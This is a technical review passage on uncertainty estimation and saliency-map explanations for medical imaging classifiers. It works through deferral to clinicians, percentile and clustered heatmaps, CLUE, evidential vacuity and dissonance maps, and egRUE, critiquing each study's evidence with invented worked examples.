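
### What happens when the clinician knows

All of the simulations that use recorded readings share the limitation that the clinician did not know the case had been deferred. The radiologists in the German mammography data were reading ordinary screening exams, most of them normal, with no AI involved. Some of the Collab-CXR radiologists did see the AI's output, but nobody had told them that a rule had selected the case for them.

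A radiologist in a working deferral system would see a different mix of images and would know why each one had been sent to them. They might read more slowly and carefully, but they might also become quicker to call an abnormality or get tired from reading so many difficult images. The recorded error rate could therefore be too high or too low.

Even a small change in the clinician's error rate would matter. In the invented example above, deferring 40% of the 1,000 X-rays leads to 56 errors, compared with 60 if the clinician reads everything. The clinician makes 40 of the 56 errors on the 400 deferred cases, an error rate of 10%. If knowing about the deferral raised that rate above 11%, the joint system would make more errors than the clinician alone. If it lowered the rate to 8%, the total would fall to 48.

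A similar problem arises with the confident cases, where Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every normal report the AI filled in and every warning it raised. In practice, radiologists could overrule both, which might correct some of the AI's mistakes and undo some of its correct answers. The researchers acknowledged that only a prospective study, with radiologists using the system, could measure this.

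## Measuring how much an explanation varies from region to region

Adding an uncertainty score to a heatmap doesn't by itself show how far to trust each part of the heatmap. *Visualizing Uncertainty and Saliency Maps of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Seo, 2019) put both into one medical imaging pipeline, but for separate tasks. It used uncertainty for outlining blood vessels in the retina and saliency maps for classifying chest X-rays, and it didn't measure the uncertainty of the saliency maps.

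*How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to add a measure of uncertainty to an explanation. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) extended the method and tested it on images of lung tissue.

### Many heatmaps for one image

The method starts from a Bayesian network's posterior, the probability distribution over its parameters, or weights, given the training data. Researchers approximate it with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble or the Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve around the weights of a network that is already trained. The method then has three steps:

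1. Draw $M$ sets of weights, $W_1, \dots, W_M$, from the approximate posterior.
2. With each set, compute a saliency map of the same image $x$, giving $R_m = R(x; W_m)$.
3. At each pixel $i$, treat the $M$ values $R_{1,i}, \dots, R_{M,i}$ as a sample from a distribution.

With $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, the distribution over maps is

$$p(R \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int \delta\big(R - R(x; W)\big)\, p(W \mid \mathcal{D})\, dW.$$

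The $\delta$ term means that each set of weights produces exactly one map, so the probability of a map is the total probability of all the weights that produce it.

Any saliency method can supply the maps. Bykov and colleagues mostly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and distributes it backwards through the network until every pixel has a share. A negative share means that the pixel counts against the class. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so it can't distinguish a region that counts against pneumonia from an irrelevant one.

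A clinician can't look through 100 heatmaps, so the method needs summaries. The simplest is the mean map:

$$\bar{R}_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} R_{m,i}$$

Bykov and colleagues proved that, for some gradient-based methods, the mean of the maps equals the map of the averaged prediction, so the mean map explains the Bayesian network's actual prediction. The proof doesn't cover Grad-CAM.

The mean doesn't show how much the sampled maps disagree, so the method also computes percentiles at each pixel. The 5th percentile gives the **intersection map**, where a pixel with a positive value is positive in about 95% of the sampled maps. The 95th percentile gives the **union map**, which is bright wherever relevance is high in even a small share of the samples. Another map colours each pixel by how often its relevance exceeds a small threshold.

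### Five maps and three regions

Here is an invented example with five sampled maps of one chest X-ray:

| | Lower right lung | Near the collarbone | Upper left lung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Map 2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Map 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Map 4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Map 5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Intersection (lowest value) | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
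| Union (highest value) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Share of maps above 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With only five maps, the lowest and highest values stand in for the 5th and 95th percentiles.

The intersection map shows only the lower right lung, so a clinician using it would look there. The union map shows that region and the one near the collarbone equally brightly. We need the standard deviation or the gap between the two maps to find where the explanation is in doubt. The gap is 0.2 in the lower right lung and 0.9 near the collarbone, so a clinician using a display of low-confidence regions would look near the collarbone. A clinician using any of these maps would have no reason to look at the upper left lung.

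The numbers would be the same whether the region near the collarbone contains a faint nodule that two of the five networks detected or only noise.

### Tests on digits and lung tissue

In 2021, Bykov and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so they knew which pixels belonged to the digit. With dropout, 99% of the positive relevance in the intersection map fell on the digit, compared with 92% for the ordinary map and 87% for the union map. But the intersection map missed much of the digit. The AUC, here the chance that a random digit pixel has a higher value than a random background pixel, was 0.17 for the intersection map, 0.53 for the ordinary map and 0.86 for the union map.

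An AUC of 0.17 is much worse than chance. A likely reason is that relevance on the digit varies between positive and negative from sample to sample, while the background stays near zero. If so, the lowest values on the digit are below those of the background, and the union map scores well partly because it marks where values fluctuate.

The medical test used 22,302 patches of tissue from 200 lung cancer cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin, labelled by pathologists. The network decided whether a patch contained cancer and was right on 87.0% of the test patches. On the cancerous patches, the researchers compared each map with the cancer cells that the pathologists had marked:

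| Map | AUC for cancer cells |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.65 |
| Mean | 0.66 |
| 5th percentile (intersection) | 0.61 |
| 50th percentile | 0.68 |
| 95th percentile (union) | 0.72 |
| 99th percentile | 0.72 |

Including less certain areas improved the match with the cancer cells by about 0.07 over the ordinary map, while scores varied between images with a standard deviation of about 0.17. The test left out cancer-free patches, so it doesn't show how much healthy tissue a union map would highlight in a screening programme, where most images are normal.

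Bykov and colleagues suggest that an expert could use the high-confidence areas to find the most significant cancer faster, and might also want to inspect the low-confidence areas to resolve the doubt. They expect the maps to speed up diagnosis and reduce the risk of missing something. They didn't test this with any experts, and the pathologists in the study only supplied the labels. They also didn't score the low-confidence areas separately, for example by counting the cancer cells in places that were bright in the union map and dark in the intersection map.

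*Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation* (2025) uses the same kind of sampling for a different purpose in surgery. It aims to show surgeons which highlighted areas to trust, so it draws attention to the stable regions. It is still an open question whether clinicians should look first at the stable or the unstable regions, and the answer may depend on whether they want to check the model's reasoning or find what it missed.

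### Grouping the maps into strategies

The percentile maps treat each pixel separately, so they can't show which regions become relevant together. In the example, maps 1 and 3 highlight the lower lung and the collarbone, while maps 2, 4 and 5 highlight only the lower lung. The model reaches the same classification in these two ways, but the union map merges them.

Clustering can separate the different prediction strategies. Bykov and colleagues rescale the sampled maps, shrink them and link each one to the most similar maps. A standard algorithm then divides the linked maps into groups. The average map of each group shows one prediction strategy, and the group's share of the samples indicates how much the network relies on it. In the example, the strategy that includes the collarbone would have a share of 40%. For one image of trousers from a standard clothing dataset, they found seven clusters,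 each emphasising different parts of the garment.

Reporting the share of sampled networks that used a region might be more useful to a clinician than a percentile map, because someone can check a specific statement such as "two fifths of the sampled networks also used this shadow". *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) gives an example from electrical engineering, in which three sampled networks correctly classified a signal that contained both a flicker and a drop in voltage. Comparing only the predicted classes would have missed that the networks' explanations differed on whether the flicker, the drop or both drove the decision.

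With dropout, though, some of the strategies may result from switching units off and have little effect on the full network's decision. Clustering also needs many samples, so an ensemble of five networks is too small to divide into meaningful groups. Bykov and colleagues found 100 samples enough for a coarse picture of the uncertainty, and the amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of samples.

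### Standard deviations and gradient-based maps

Later work has often used the mean and standard deviation. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025) calculates both from Grad-CAM maps of children's chest X-rays over 20 dropout passes, and presents the standard deviation map as a guide to where the explanation is unreliable.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, compared four ways to sample networks, each paired with two saliency methods, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation traces the class score back through the network and keeps only positive signals. Integrated gradients adds up gradients while a blank picture gradually turns into the real one. They used small photographs of objects and facial expressions, not medical images.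 In the examples they showed, guided backpropagation gave more stable maps.

A stable explanation can still be inaccurate, since a method that traced the edges in a picture regardless of what the network had learned would give very stable maps. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, therefore proposed randomising the network's weights or its training data to check whether the explanation's uncertainty changes. Ensembles seemed to pass these checks consistently.

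Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's comparison of the eight combinations also included a test that casts doubt on standard deviation maps. They deleted each image's pixels in order of importance, ranked first by the mean map and then by the standard deviation map, and measured how the class score changed. For photographs of trucks, with an ensemble and guided backpropagation, the area under the curve was 0.62 with the mean and 0.59 with the standard deviation (lower is better). Most of the other results were similarly close.

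The pixels with the most variable relevance were about as important to the network as the pixels with the highest relevance. The two maps probably highlight mostly the same pixels, because large values have more room to vary. A bright patch on a standard deviation map may therefore show only that a region is important, and a clinician could misread that region as uncertain.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also divide the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation:

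$$CV_i = \frac{\text{standard deviation at } i}{\text{mean at } i}$$

In the worked example, the coefficient of variation is 0.08 for the lower lung and 1.23 for the collarbone, which separates them well. But the ratio is unstable when the mean is close to zero. A patch of background with values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 has a coefficient of 2, so it would look more doubtful than the collarbone. A usable display would have to hide regions with very low relevance. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro left human evaluation to future work.

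### A consistency score as a prompt for a second opinion

*Towards trustworthy digital health*, an article in PeerJ Computer Science, summarizes the agreement between heatmaps as one number, $\Phi$. It proposes displaying this number beside the diagnosis. A low value would signal caution and might prompt a second opinion.

The score compares the Grad-CAM maps $S_x$ and $S_y$ from two networks. The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how alike two images look and is 1 when they are identical. For $n$ images, the score for the pair is

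$$\Psi(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\, \mathrm{SSIM}(S_x^i, S_y^i)\big)\,\eta_i,$$

where $\eta_i$ is 1 if both networks classify image $i$ correctly and −1 otherwise. $\Phi$ is the average of $\Psi$ over all pairs of networks.

As defined, the score can't be used as proposed, because it requires the correct diagnosis, which isn't known when a new patient's image arrives, and it averages over a set of images. A hospital could drop $\eta_i$ and average the similarity of the maps for one patient, but the article doesn't test that version. Even then, the result would be a single number for the whole image, which wouldn't show where the networks disagree.

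The tests used 13 networks of different designs, trained to detect melanoma and to grade diabetic retinopathy. On skin lesions, the networks had similar accuracy, from 77% to 82%, but mostly low consistency scores. For benign lesions, the highest score between two different networks was 0.53, and the average over all pairs works out at about 0.18. For malignant lesions, the average is about 0.02. According to the article, malignant lesions may be more ambiguous or varied, leading networks to learn to recognise them in different ways.

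This conclusion is unreliable because the reported numbers are inconsistent. The score for AlexNet and DenseNet on benign lesions is 0.96 in the text but 0.22 in the table. In the benign table, the entries for each network paired with itself also nearly match that network's reported sensitivity for melanoma, and in the malignant table most of these entries match its specificity. One set of labels may therefore be reversed.

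A network's average consistency score had almost no correlation with its accuracy. The article presents this as a sign that $\Phi$ measures something that accuracy doesn't. That may be true, but the study didn't test whether cases with low scores are more likely to be misdiagnosed, and no clinicians used the score.

### When every network makes the same mistake

The main objection to all these measures is that if all the networks rely on the same shortcut, such as the chest drain, both their predictions and their heatmaps will agree. The intersection map will then show the drain as the most certain part of the explanation.

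Bykov and colleagues found this effect in photographs of horses. Many of the training photographs carried a watermark, which the network had learned to use. The watermark was bright in the 5th percentile map, so nearly all the sampled networks relied on it. They regard this as a strength of the method, because a bright spot that appears in 95% of the samples shows something the network relies on systematically, while one in a single heatmap might be an accident.

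This is a good reply when the user is a developer looking for faults in a model. It also works for a clinician if the misleading feature is as obvious as a watermark or a chest drain, since a radiologist can see that a drain isn't a collapsed lung. It doesn't help when the feature is hard to recognise, such as a faint texture left by one hospital's scanner.

The PeerJ score partly addresses the problem by penalising pairs of networks that rely on similar regions and get the answer wrong. But two networks that both detect the drain and correctly report a collapsed lung would get a high score. If a patient still has a drain but the lung has already re-expanded, the same networks could both wrongly report a collapsed lung with a stable heatmap. A rule that defers only unstable explanations would not send that patient's X-ray to a clinician.

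## Tracing a prediction's uncertainty to regions of the image

Unlike an explanation-variability map, an uncertainty-attribution map is meant to show which parts of an image make the classification uncertain. This is appealing for deferral because the same calculation could provide both a reason for the review and a place to start it.

### Changing the image until the network is sure

One way to find the source of the doubt is to alter the image until the network becomes sure, then see what changed. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, did this with a generative model, a second network that compresses an image into a short code $z$ and turns any code back into a plausible image $g(z)$. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), starts from the code of the original image $x_0$ and adjusts it step by step to make this sum as small as possible:

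$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H(y \mid g(z)) + d(g(z), x_0)$$

The first term is the classifier's uncertainty about the new image, and the second is the distance between the new image and the original, which keeps the changes small. The generative model restricts the search to images that look real. Changing the pixels directly would be simpler, but the search could then produce meaningless noise, which can also make a network confident.

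For an X-ray with a faint shadow that might be pneumonia, CLUE could return the same chest without the shadow, and the difference between the two images would mark the shadow as the source of the uncertainty. It could also return a chest with a denser shadow, which the network confidently classifies as pneumonia. *δ-CLUE* (2021) generates a set of alternatives for one image, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds ways to make the set more varied. If the alternatives change different parts of the chest, no single difference map shows every region that contributes to the uncertainty.

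Antorán and colleagues suggest using an ordinary saliency map when the network is confident and CLUE when it isn't, because an explanation of an uncertain prediction may mostly reflect chance factors in training, such as the random starting parameters. They also describe a doctor using CLUE's explanation to focus on the features that the model treats as anomalous. Their user study instead tested whether CLUE helped people predict which new inputs would leave the network uncertain. It did, which is useful to a developer but is little evidence that it helps doctors find disease.

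CLUE's map may also leave out subtle findings. The generative model never reproduces an image perfectly, so Antorán and colleagues suppress small differences by multiplying each one by its own size. A difference of 0.8 becomes 0.64, but a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so a faint nodule could disappear along with the noise.

### Dividing the uncertainty among the pixels

The difference between two images doesn't show how much each change contributed to the uncertainty. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, calculated this with a path integral. They start from a similar image $x^0$ that the network classifies with almost no uncertainty and gradually turn it into the patient's image $x$. The entropy $H$ changes a little at each step, and the gradient shows how much of the change came from each pixel. With $\delta(\alpha)$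 for the image at stage $\alpha$ of the path, the contribution of pixel $i$ is

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H(\delta(\alpha))}{\partial \delta_i(\alpha)}\, \frac{d \delta_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i a_i = H(x) - H(x^0) \approx H(x).$$

For an X-ray with an entropy of 0.67, the lower right lung might contribute 0.50, the collarbone 0.25 and the heart −0.08. The negative value means the heart makes the network more certain.

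The choice of path matters in integrated gradients. The path usually starts from a black image, and the partly darkened images along it don't resemble the training data. Perez and colleagues used a generative model to keep the path realistic. They then blurred the pixels that contributed most to the uncertainty and measured how far it fell. In a test on whether faces were smiling, blurring guided by their maps had removed 39% of the uncertainty by the 10% stage, compared with 9% for ordinary integrated gradients and 3% for CLUE. On handwritten digits, the realistic path made almost no difference, provided that it started from an image the model classified confidently.

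Both CLUE and the path method need a generative model and a new search for every image. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoided this with UA-Backprop, which takes a single backward pass through an ensemble. It first divides the uncertainty among the classes. For total uncertainty, a class with average probability $\bar{p}_k$ receives $-\bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k$. It then passes these amounts back to the logits of each network, and from there to the pixels:

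$$A(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{k} U_k^m\, R_k^m(x)$$

Here $U_k^m$ is the uncertainty assigned to the logit for class $k$ in network $m$, and $R_k^m$ is a saliency map for that logit, scaled so that its pixels sum to one. In blurring tests on digits, house numbers and small photographs, epistemic uncertainty fell by an average of 61% with UA-Backprop's maps, compared with 39% with CLUE.

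The pixel values in $A(x)$ always add up to the total uncertainty. Wang and colleagues present this as a desirable property, and it makes the map easier to read. But it isn't evidence that the map is correct, because a map that spread the uncertainty evenly over every pixel would have the same property.

Blurring tests are better evidence, but neither of these studies used medical images, and the tests don't check whether the network's new prediction is correct. If blurring the faint shadow makes the network predict "no pneumonia" with high confidence, the map gets a good score even if the patient has pneumonia. A good score therefore shows that the region influenced the network's uncertainty, but a clinician would still have to determine whether that uncertainty was justified.

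### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A radiologist might want to know what kind of uncertainty a region causes. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called the Uncertainty Activation Map, which maps two kinds separately. Vacuity is a lack of evidence for any class, and dissonance is evidence that supports several classes at once.

It relies on evidential deep learning, in which a single network estimates the amount of evidence for each class, so there is no need for dropout runs or an ensemble. Write $e_k \ge 0$ for the evidence for class $k$ out of $K$. The network's output defines a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, with parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. Their sum is the Dirichlet strength $S$, and the rest follows from it:

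$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1), \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad u + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k = 1.$$

The belief $b_k$ is the share of the total that supports class $k$, and the vacuity $u$ is the share that supports no particular class. The expected probability of class $k$ is $(e_k + 1)/S$, which is its belief plus an equal share of the vacuity.

Suppose the three classes are pneumonia, an old scar and a normal chest. Here are three invented X-rays:

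| Evidence | Beliefs | Vacuity | Expected probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 4, 0 | 0.46, 0.31, 0 | 0.23 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.08 |
| 60, 40, 0 | 0.58, 0.39, 0 | 0.03 | 0.59, 0.40, 0.01 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

In the first row, $S$ is 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so the belief in pneumonia is 6/13 and the vacuity is 3/13. The second X-ray has similar probabilities but ten times the evidence, which is still divided between pneumonia and a scar. In the third, the network has found no evidence for any class.

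The word "evidence" can mislead because it refers to an output of the network, not a count of anything in the image. The network's output for an unfamiliar image depends on its training. Jeong and colleagues trained theirs partly on images altered with added noise, shuffled pixels, inverted brightness or random rotation, which they labelled as maximally uncertain. They then showed that vacuity stays high while a handwritten 9 slowly turns upside down. Because the training included rotation, this result gives only weak support for expecting high vacuity when an image is altered in ways the training didn't cover.

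### From evidence to maps

The evidence describes the whole image. To spread it over the image, Jeong and colleagues make a saliency map for each class with FullGrad, a method that counts the influence of the network's constant terms as well as the influence of the pixels. They scale each map to run from 0 to 1. With $G_k(x,y)$ for the scaled map of class $k$, the vacuity at a place is

$$u(x,y) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\, G_k(x,y).$$

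The dissonance map uses only classes with a belief above 0.1. For each of the $n$ pairs of such classes, it multiplies three factors, and then it averages over the pairs:

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \frac{|G_i - G_j|}{G_i + G_j}\right) \cdot \frac{G_i + G_j}{2} \cdot \frac{b_i + b_j}{2}$$

The first factor is high when the place matters about equally to both classes, the second when it matters a lot, and the third when the network assigns high belief to both. The product of the first two factors is the smaller of the two saliency values, $G_i$ and $G_j$, so dissonance at a place is that smaller value times the average belief.

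Now take the X-ray with evidence 6, 4 and 0, and compare a shadow in the lower right lung with a strip outside the body at the edge of the picture:

| | Shadow | Edge of the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency for pneumonia, scar, normal | 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |
| Vacuity | 1 − (0.46 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.8) = 0.34 | 1 − (0.46 × 0.1 + 0.31 × 0.1) = 0.92 |
| Dissonance | 0.8 × 0.385 = 0.31 | 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.04 |

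The dissonance map highlights the shadow, as we would want, but the vacuity map is nearly three times as high at the edge of the image, where there is nothing to see.

The vacuity map is one minus a weighted saliency map, so any region that has no influence on any class has a vacuity of 1. This includes the air around the patient, even when the network is almost certain of its answer. The map also doesn't divide the whole image's vacuity among its regions, since no region can have a vacuity below that overall value (0.23 in this example).

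If the software also stretches each map to fill the colour scale, confident and uncertain predictions can look the same. With belief $b$ in a single class, the vacuity ranges from $1-b$ to 1. Rescaling it to range from 0 to 1 gives $1 - G$ for any $b$.

This map wouldn't help anyone find a missed nodule. Unlike most of the other maps, it would be bright over the nodule, but it would be just as bright over the shoulder.

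The dissonance map has a different gap, because it shows conflict only where two classes rely on the same part of the image. In one of Jeong and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a parachutist above the Statue of Liberty, the network's prediction is split between "parachute" (0.47) and "church" (0.33). The evidence for the two classes comes from different objects, and the researchers say that the dissonance map locates the conflict on both. But their formula gives zero dissonance to any place that matters to only one of the two classes, so any signal must come from slight overlaps. A chest X-ray could pose the same problem if an opaque patch of lung suggested pneumonia and an enlarged heart suggested heart failure. The overall dissonance would be high, but the map could be almost dark.

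Jeong and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. The beliefs come from the whole image, and the maps only distribute them across it. A dog's face might give a belief of 0.9 on its own and its half-hidden body only 0.3, but the method can't show this without testing the two separately. Jeong and colleagues suggest cutting the image into perhaps 50 segments and running the network on each, which would be slower but might suit scans with several lesions.

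### Deleting pixels to test the maps

Jeong and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest, then in reverse order, and comparing how the two orders affected the network's belief in the correct class. For the vacuity map, a negative difference means that belief fell less when the high-vacuity pixels were deleted first. They also tried integrated gradients and SHAP in place of FullGrad. SHAP divides a score among pixels by comparing the image with reference images.

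| Images | FullGrad | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.57 |
| Small photographs | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| House numbers | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Larger photographs | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Brain MRI (Alzheimer's disease) | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.54 |

All the differences are negative. I don't think the test can show that the vacuity maps find the regions that drive uncertainty, though Jeong and colleagues take the result as confirmation.

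Deleting background harms a prediction much less than deleting the parts of the image the network relies on does, so one minus any reasonable saliency map would pass the test.

A stricter test is whether deleting the high-vacuity pixels makes the network more certain, as the researchers expected. The scores appear to measure the average fall in belief, and in 14 of the 15 combinations belief fell when those pixels were deleted first. The exception was SHAP on handwritten digits, where belief rose very slightly. The researchers also chose the correctly classified images with the highest belief, so they tested the uncertainty maps mostly on images where the network had little uncertainty.

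The dissonance maps did somewhat better, since deleting high-dissonance pixels first usually had the larger effect, but the differences were small, from 0.05 to 0.23 outside the MRI scans. Only five of the digits and 33 of the brain scans had any dissonance to explain.

FullGrad, the method that Jeong and colleagues recommend, barely worked on the brain scans, the only medical images tested. Its vacuity difference was −0.04, and its dissonance difference was 0.02, compared with 0.38 for integrated gradients. The article's averages favour FullGrad for belief and dissonance. The article describes them as covering all five collections, but they match the averages of the four non-medical ones. With the brain scans included, integrated gradients has the better average for belief, vacuity and dissonance.

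### An Alzheimer's scan whose numbers don't add up

*Visualizing Uncertainty* uses a brain scan from a collection of 6,400 as its medical example. The network, which sorts scans into four stages of dementia, gave this one a belief of 0.49 for very mild dementia, 0.36 for mild dementia and 0 for the other two classes. The article reports a vacuity of 0.37 and a dissonance of 0.71.

These figures can't all be right, because beliefs and vacuity must add up to 1 and here they add up to 1.22. If the beliefs are correct, the vacuity should be 0.15. The article's other examples add up, apart from rounding, and their overall dissonance is about twice the smaller of the two beliefs. The overall dissonance here, 0.71, fits that pattern, so the vacuity is probably the wrong number.

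The error changes how the scan should be interpreted. Jeong and colleagues describe the evidence as both conflicting and insufficient. With a vacuity of 0.15, the scan would be missing less evidence than their photograph of a cat that the network confuses with a dog (0.28). The problem would be conflicting evidence for two neighbouring stages, so a doctor might, for example, look for signs that separate the stages instead of ordering another scan.

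They also say that the framework identifies scans that need further clinical review and that its maps can help medical professionals understand where the model lacks confidence. But the study didn't test whether the network made more errors on scans with high vacuity or dissonance, and no radiologist judged whether the highlighted parts of the brain were worth inspecting. The observation that belief follows diagnostic difficulty, with early stages harder to tell apart, is based on this one scan.

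### Weighting reconstruction error by importance

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) adds a decoder to the classifier and trains it to reconstruct the input image from the classifier's internal features. The decoder should reconstruct images well when they resemble the training data and badly when they don't. Regions where the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ differs from the image $x$ may therefore be unlike the data the classifier was trained on.

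Adding up the differences over all pixels gives the Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate (RUE). The new version, egRUE, gives more weight to pixels that matter to the classification. With $\phi_j$ for the influence of pixel $j$, from a relative of integrated gradients called expected gradients, the weights and the uncertainty are

$$\omega_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}, \qquad \sigma_e(x) = \sum_j |x_j - \hat{x}_j|\, \omega_j.$$

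Each term of the sum is one pixel's contribution, so the map comes with the score at no extra cost. In an invented X-ray with three regions:

| | Reconstruction error | Weight | Contribution to egRUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower right lung | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| Near the collarbone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Metal marker at the edge | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

RUE would highlight the metal marker. egRUE's weights rank the lower right lung highest, and the marker almost disappears. This avoids the background problem of the vacuity map. Wang and colleagues prove that egRUE assigns zero to any feature the classifier doesn't use, which they count as an advantage. But if the classifier has ignored an unusual nodule that the decoder fails to reconstruct, egRUE hides the nodule, while RUE would show it as bright.

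They tested egRUE on two image collections, retinal cross-sections and photographs of blood cells, and on two sets of patient records. Its AUC for separating wrong classifications from correct ones was 0.930 on the blood cells and 0.786 on the retinal images, where a deep ensemble scored 0.757. It took 0.002 seconds per image, about a fifth of the ensemble's time. The gains claimed in the abstract sound larger because they are relative. For instance, the 151% gain in reliability over ensembles is a rise in the correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.22 to 0.55 on the blood cells.

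The test sets make these results hard to interpret. Half of the blood cell images came from a different collection than the training images, and egRUE separated the two collections almost perfectly (AUC 0.997). If the classifier made most of its mistakes on the unfamiliar half, a score that only reflected the source of each image would do well at finding errors. Such a score would still be useful to a hospital with a new scanner, but it wouldn't help choose between patients scanned on the same machine. Separate results for each source would show whether egRUE can also find errors among images from the same source.

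The weighting improves the score only slightly. On the retinal images, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.120 with the weights and 0.129 without them, and on the blood cells it was 0.139 with them and 0.142 without. Most of the performance seems to come from the reconstruction error. The researchers also prove that egRUE places upper and lower bounds on the prediction error, but the proof assumes a network with only linear, invertible layers, an assumption that practical image classifiers don't meet.

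The evidence for the maps is more limited. Wang and colleagues show two misclassified images. In one, egRUE highlights a triangular area typical of swelling in the diabetic retina, and in the other, the indented nucleus of an immature blood cell. Both are sensible places to look, and the unweighted maps are much messier. In a removal test on the blood cells, egRUE scored 0.148, compared with 0.144 with integrated gradients and 0.133 with Grad-CAM, so the choice of saliency method made only a small difference. A survey of five medical experts measured their confidence in the predictions but didn't test whether the maps directed them to the right region.

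The patient records provide the clearest example of how such an explanation could help. For one man whom the model wrongly classified as having lung cancer, the largest share of the uncertainty came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that the doctor would need to know how much he smoked. A named feature like this helps a clinician decide what to ask next, but a bright patch of pixels rarely does, because the clinician still has to work out what is unusual about it.

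### Letting the network take a second look

An uncertainty map can also direct further analysis by the software. Venkatraman, Pavan Kumar S and colleagues (2025), in *UGPL*, built a system for CT images that works in four steps:

1. A first network classifies the whole image and estimates the evidence at each position on a coarse grid, which gives an uncertainty map.
2. The system cuts out the patch with the highest uncertainty, masks that area and its surroundings, and repeats this until it has several separate patches.
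3. A second network classifies each patch and gives each answer a confidence score.
4. A small third network decides how much weight to give the whole-image answer and how much to give the patches.

The last two steps use weighted averages of the logits. With $z_k$ and $c_k$ for the logits and confidence of patch $k$, $z_g$ for the logits from the whole image and $w$ for the weight from the third network,

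$$z_{\text{local}} = \frac{\sum_k c_k z_k}{\sum_k c_k}, \qquad z_{\text{final}} = w\, z_g + (1 - w)\, z_{\text{local}}.$$

This uncertainty map is computed from evidence estimated at each position, whereas the vacuity map spreads one set of beliefs over the image. The network is still trained on diagnoses of the whole image, which don't indicate where a lesion is.

Venkatraman and colleagues report accuracy gains over earlier classifiers of 3.29% for kidney abnormalities, 2.46% for lung cancer and 8.08% for COVID-19. Some of the earlier classifiers did badly on the COVID-19 images, including one that was only 48% accurate at choosing between two classes. The extra networks and the closer view of the image could also account for some of the gains. Comparing patches chosen using the uncertainty map with patches chosen at random or from an ordinary saliency map would test whether the uncertainty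 map itself improves accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tried something similar with UA-Backprop on small photographs and digits. To reduce the influence of misleading regions, they first considered multiplying the network's features by one minus the uncertainty map. They noticed that this gives a high weight to unimportant background, a fault the vacuity map shares, so they also multiplied by the uncertainty map itself, which lowers the background's weight. After retraining on a few hundred to a few thousand images, average accuracy was 51.4%, compared with 48.8% without the maps.

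In both systems, the measured improvement is in a network's performance, and a clinician might need different patches. Venkatraman and colleagues' second network helps because the first works on a coarse grid and can lose small details. A radiologist who has already examined the whole CT image at full resolution doesn't have that problem, and may learn nothing from looking at the same patch again.

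## Laboratory tests of whether heatmaps are accurate

Most explanation-variability and uncertainty-attribution maps are built from saliency maps, so errors in the saliency maps carry over to them. A saliency map can fail in faithfulness, by not showing what the network used, or in localization, by missing the abnormality an expert would mark.

A network might report a collapsed lung because it has detected a chest drain. A heatmap that highlights the drain is then faithful, since removing the drain from the image would lower the network's score for collapsed lung. But it fails a localization test, because a radiologist would outline the pocket of air at the edge of the lung. A heatmap that highlights the air would pass that test but misrepresent what the network relied on. A clinician looking for the collapsed lung would find the map of the air more useful, but a developer checking the network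 needs the map of the drain.

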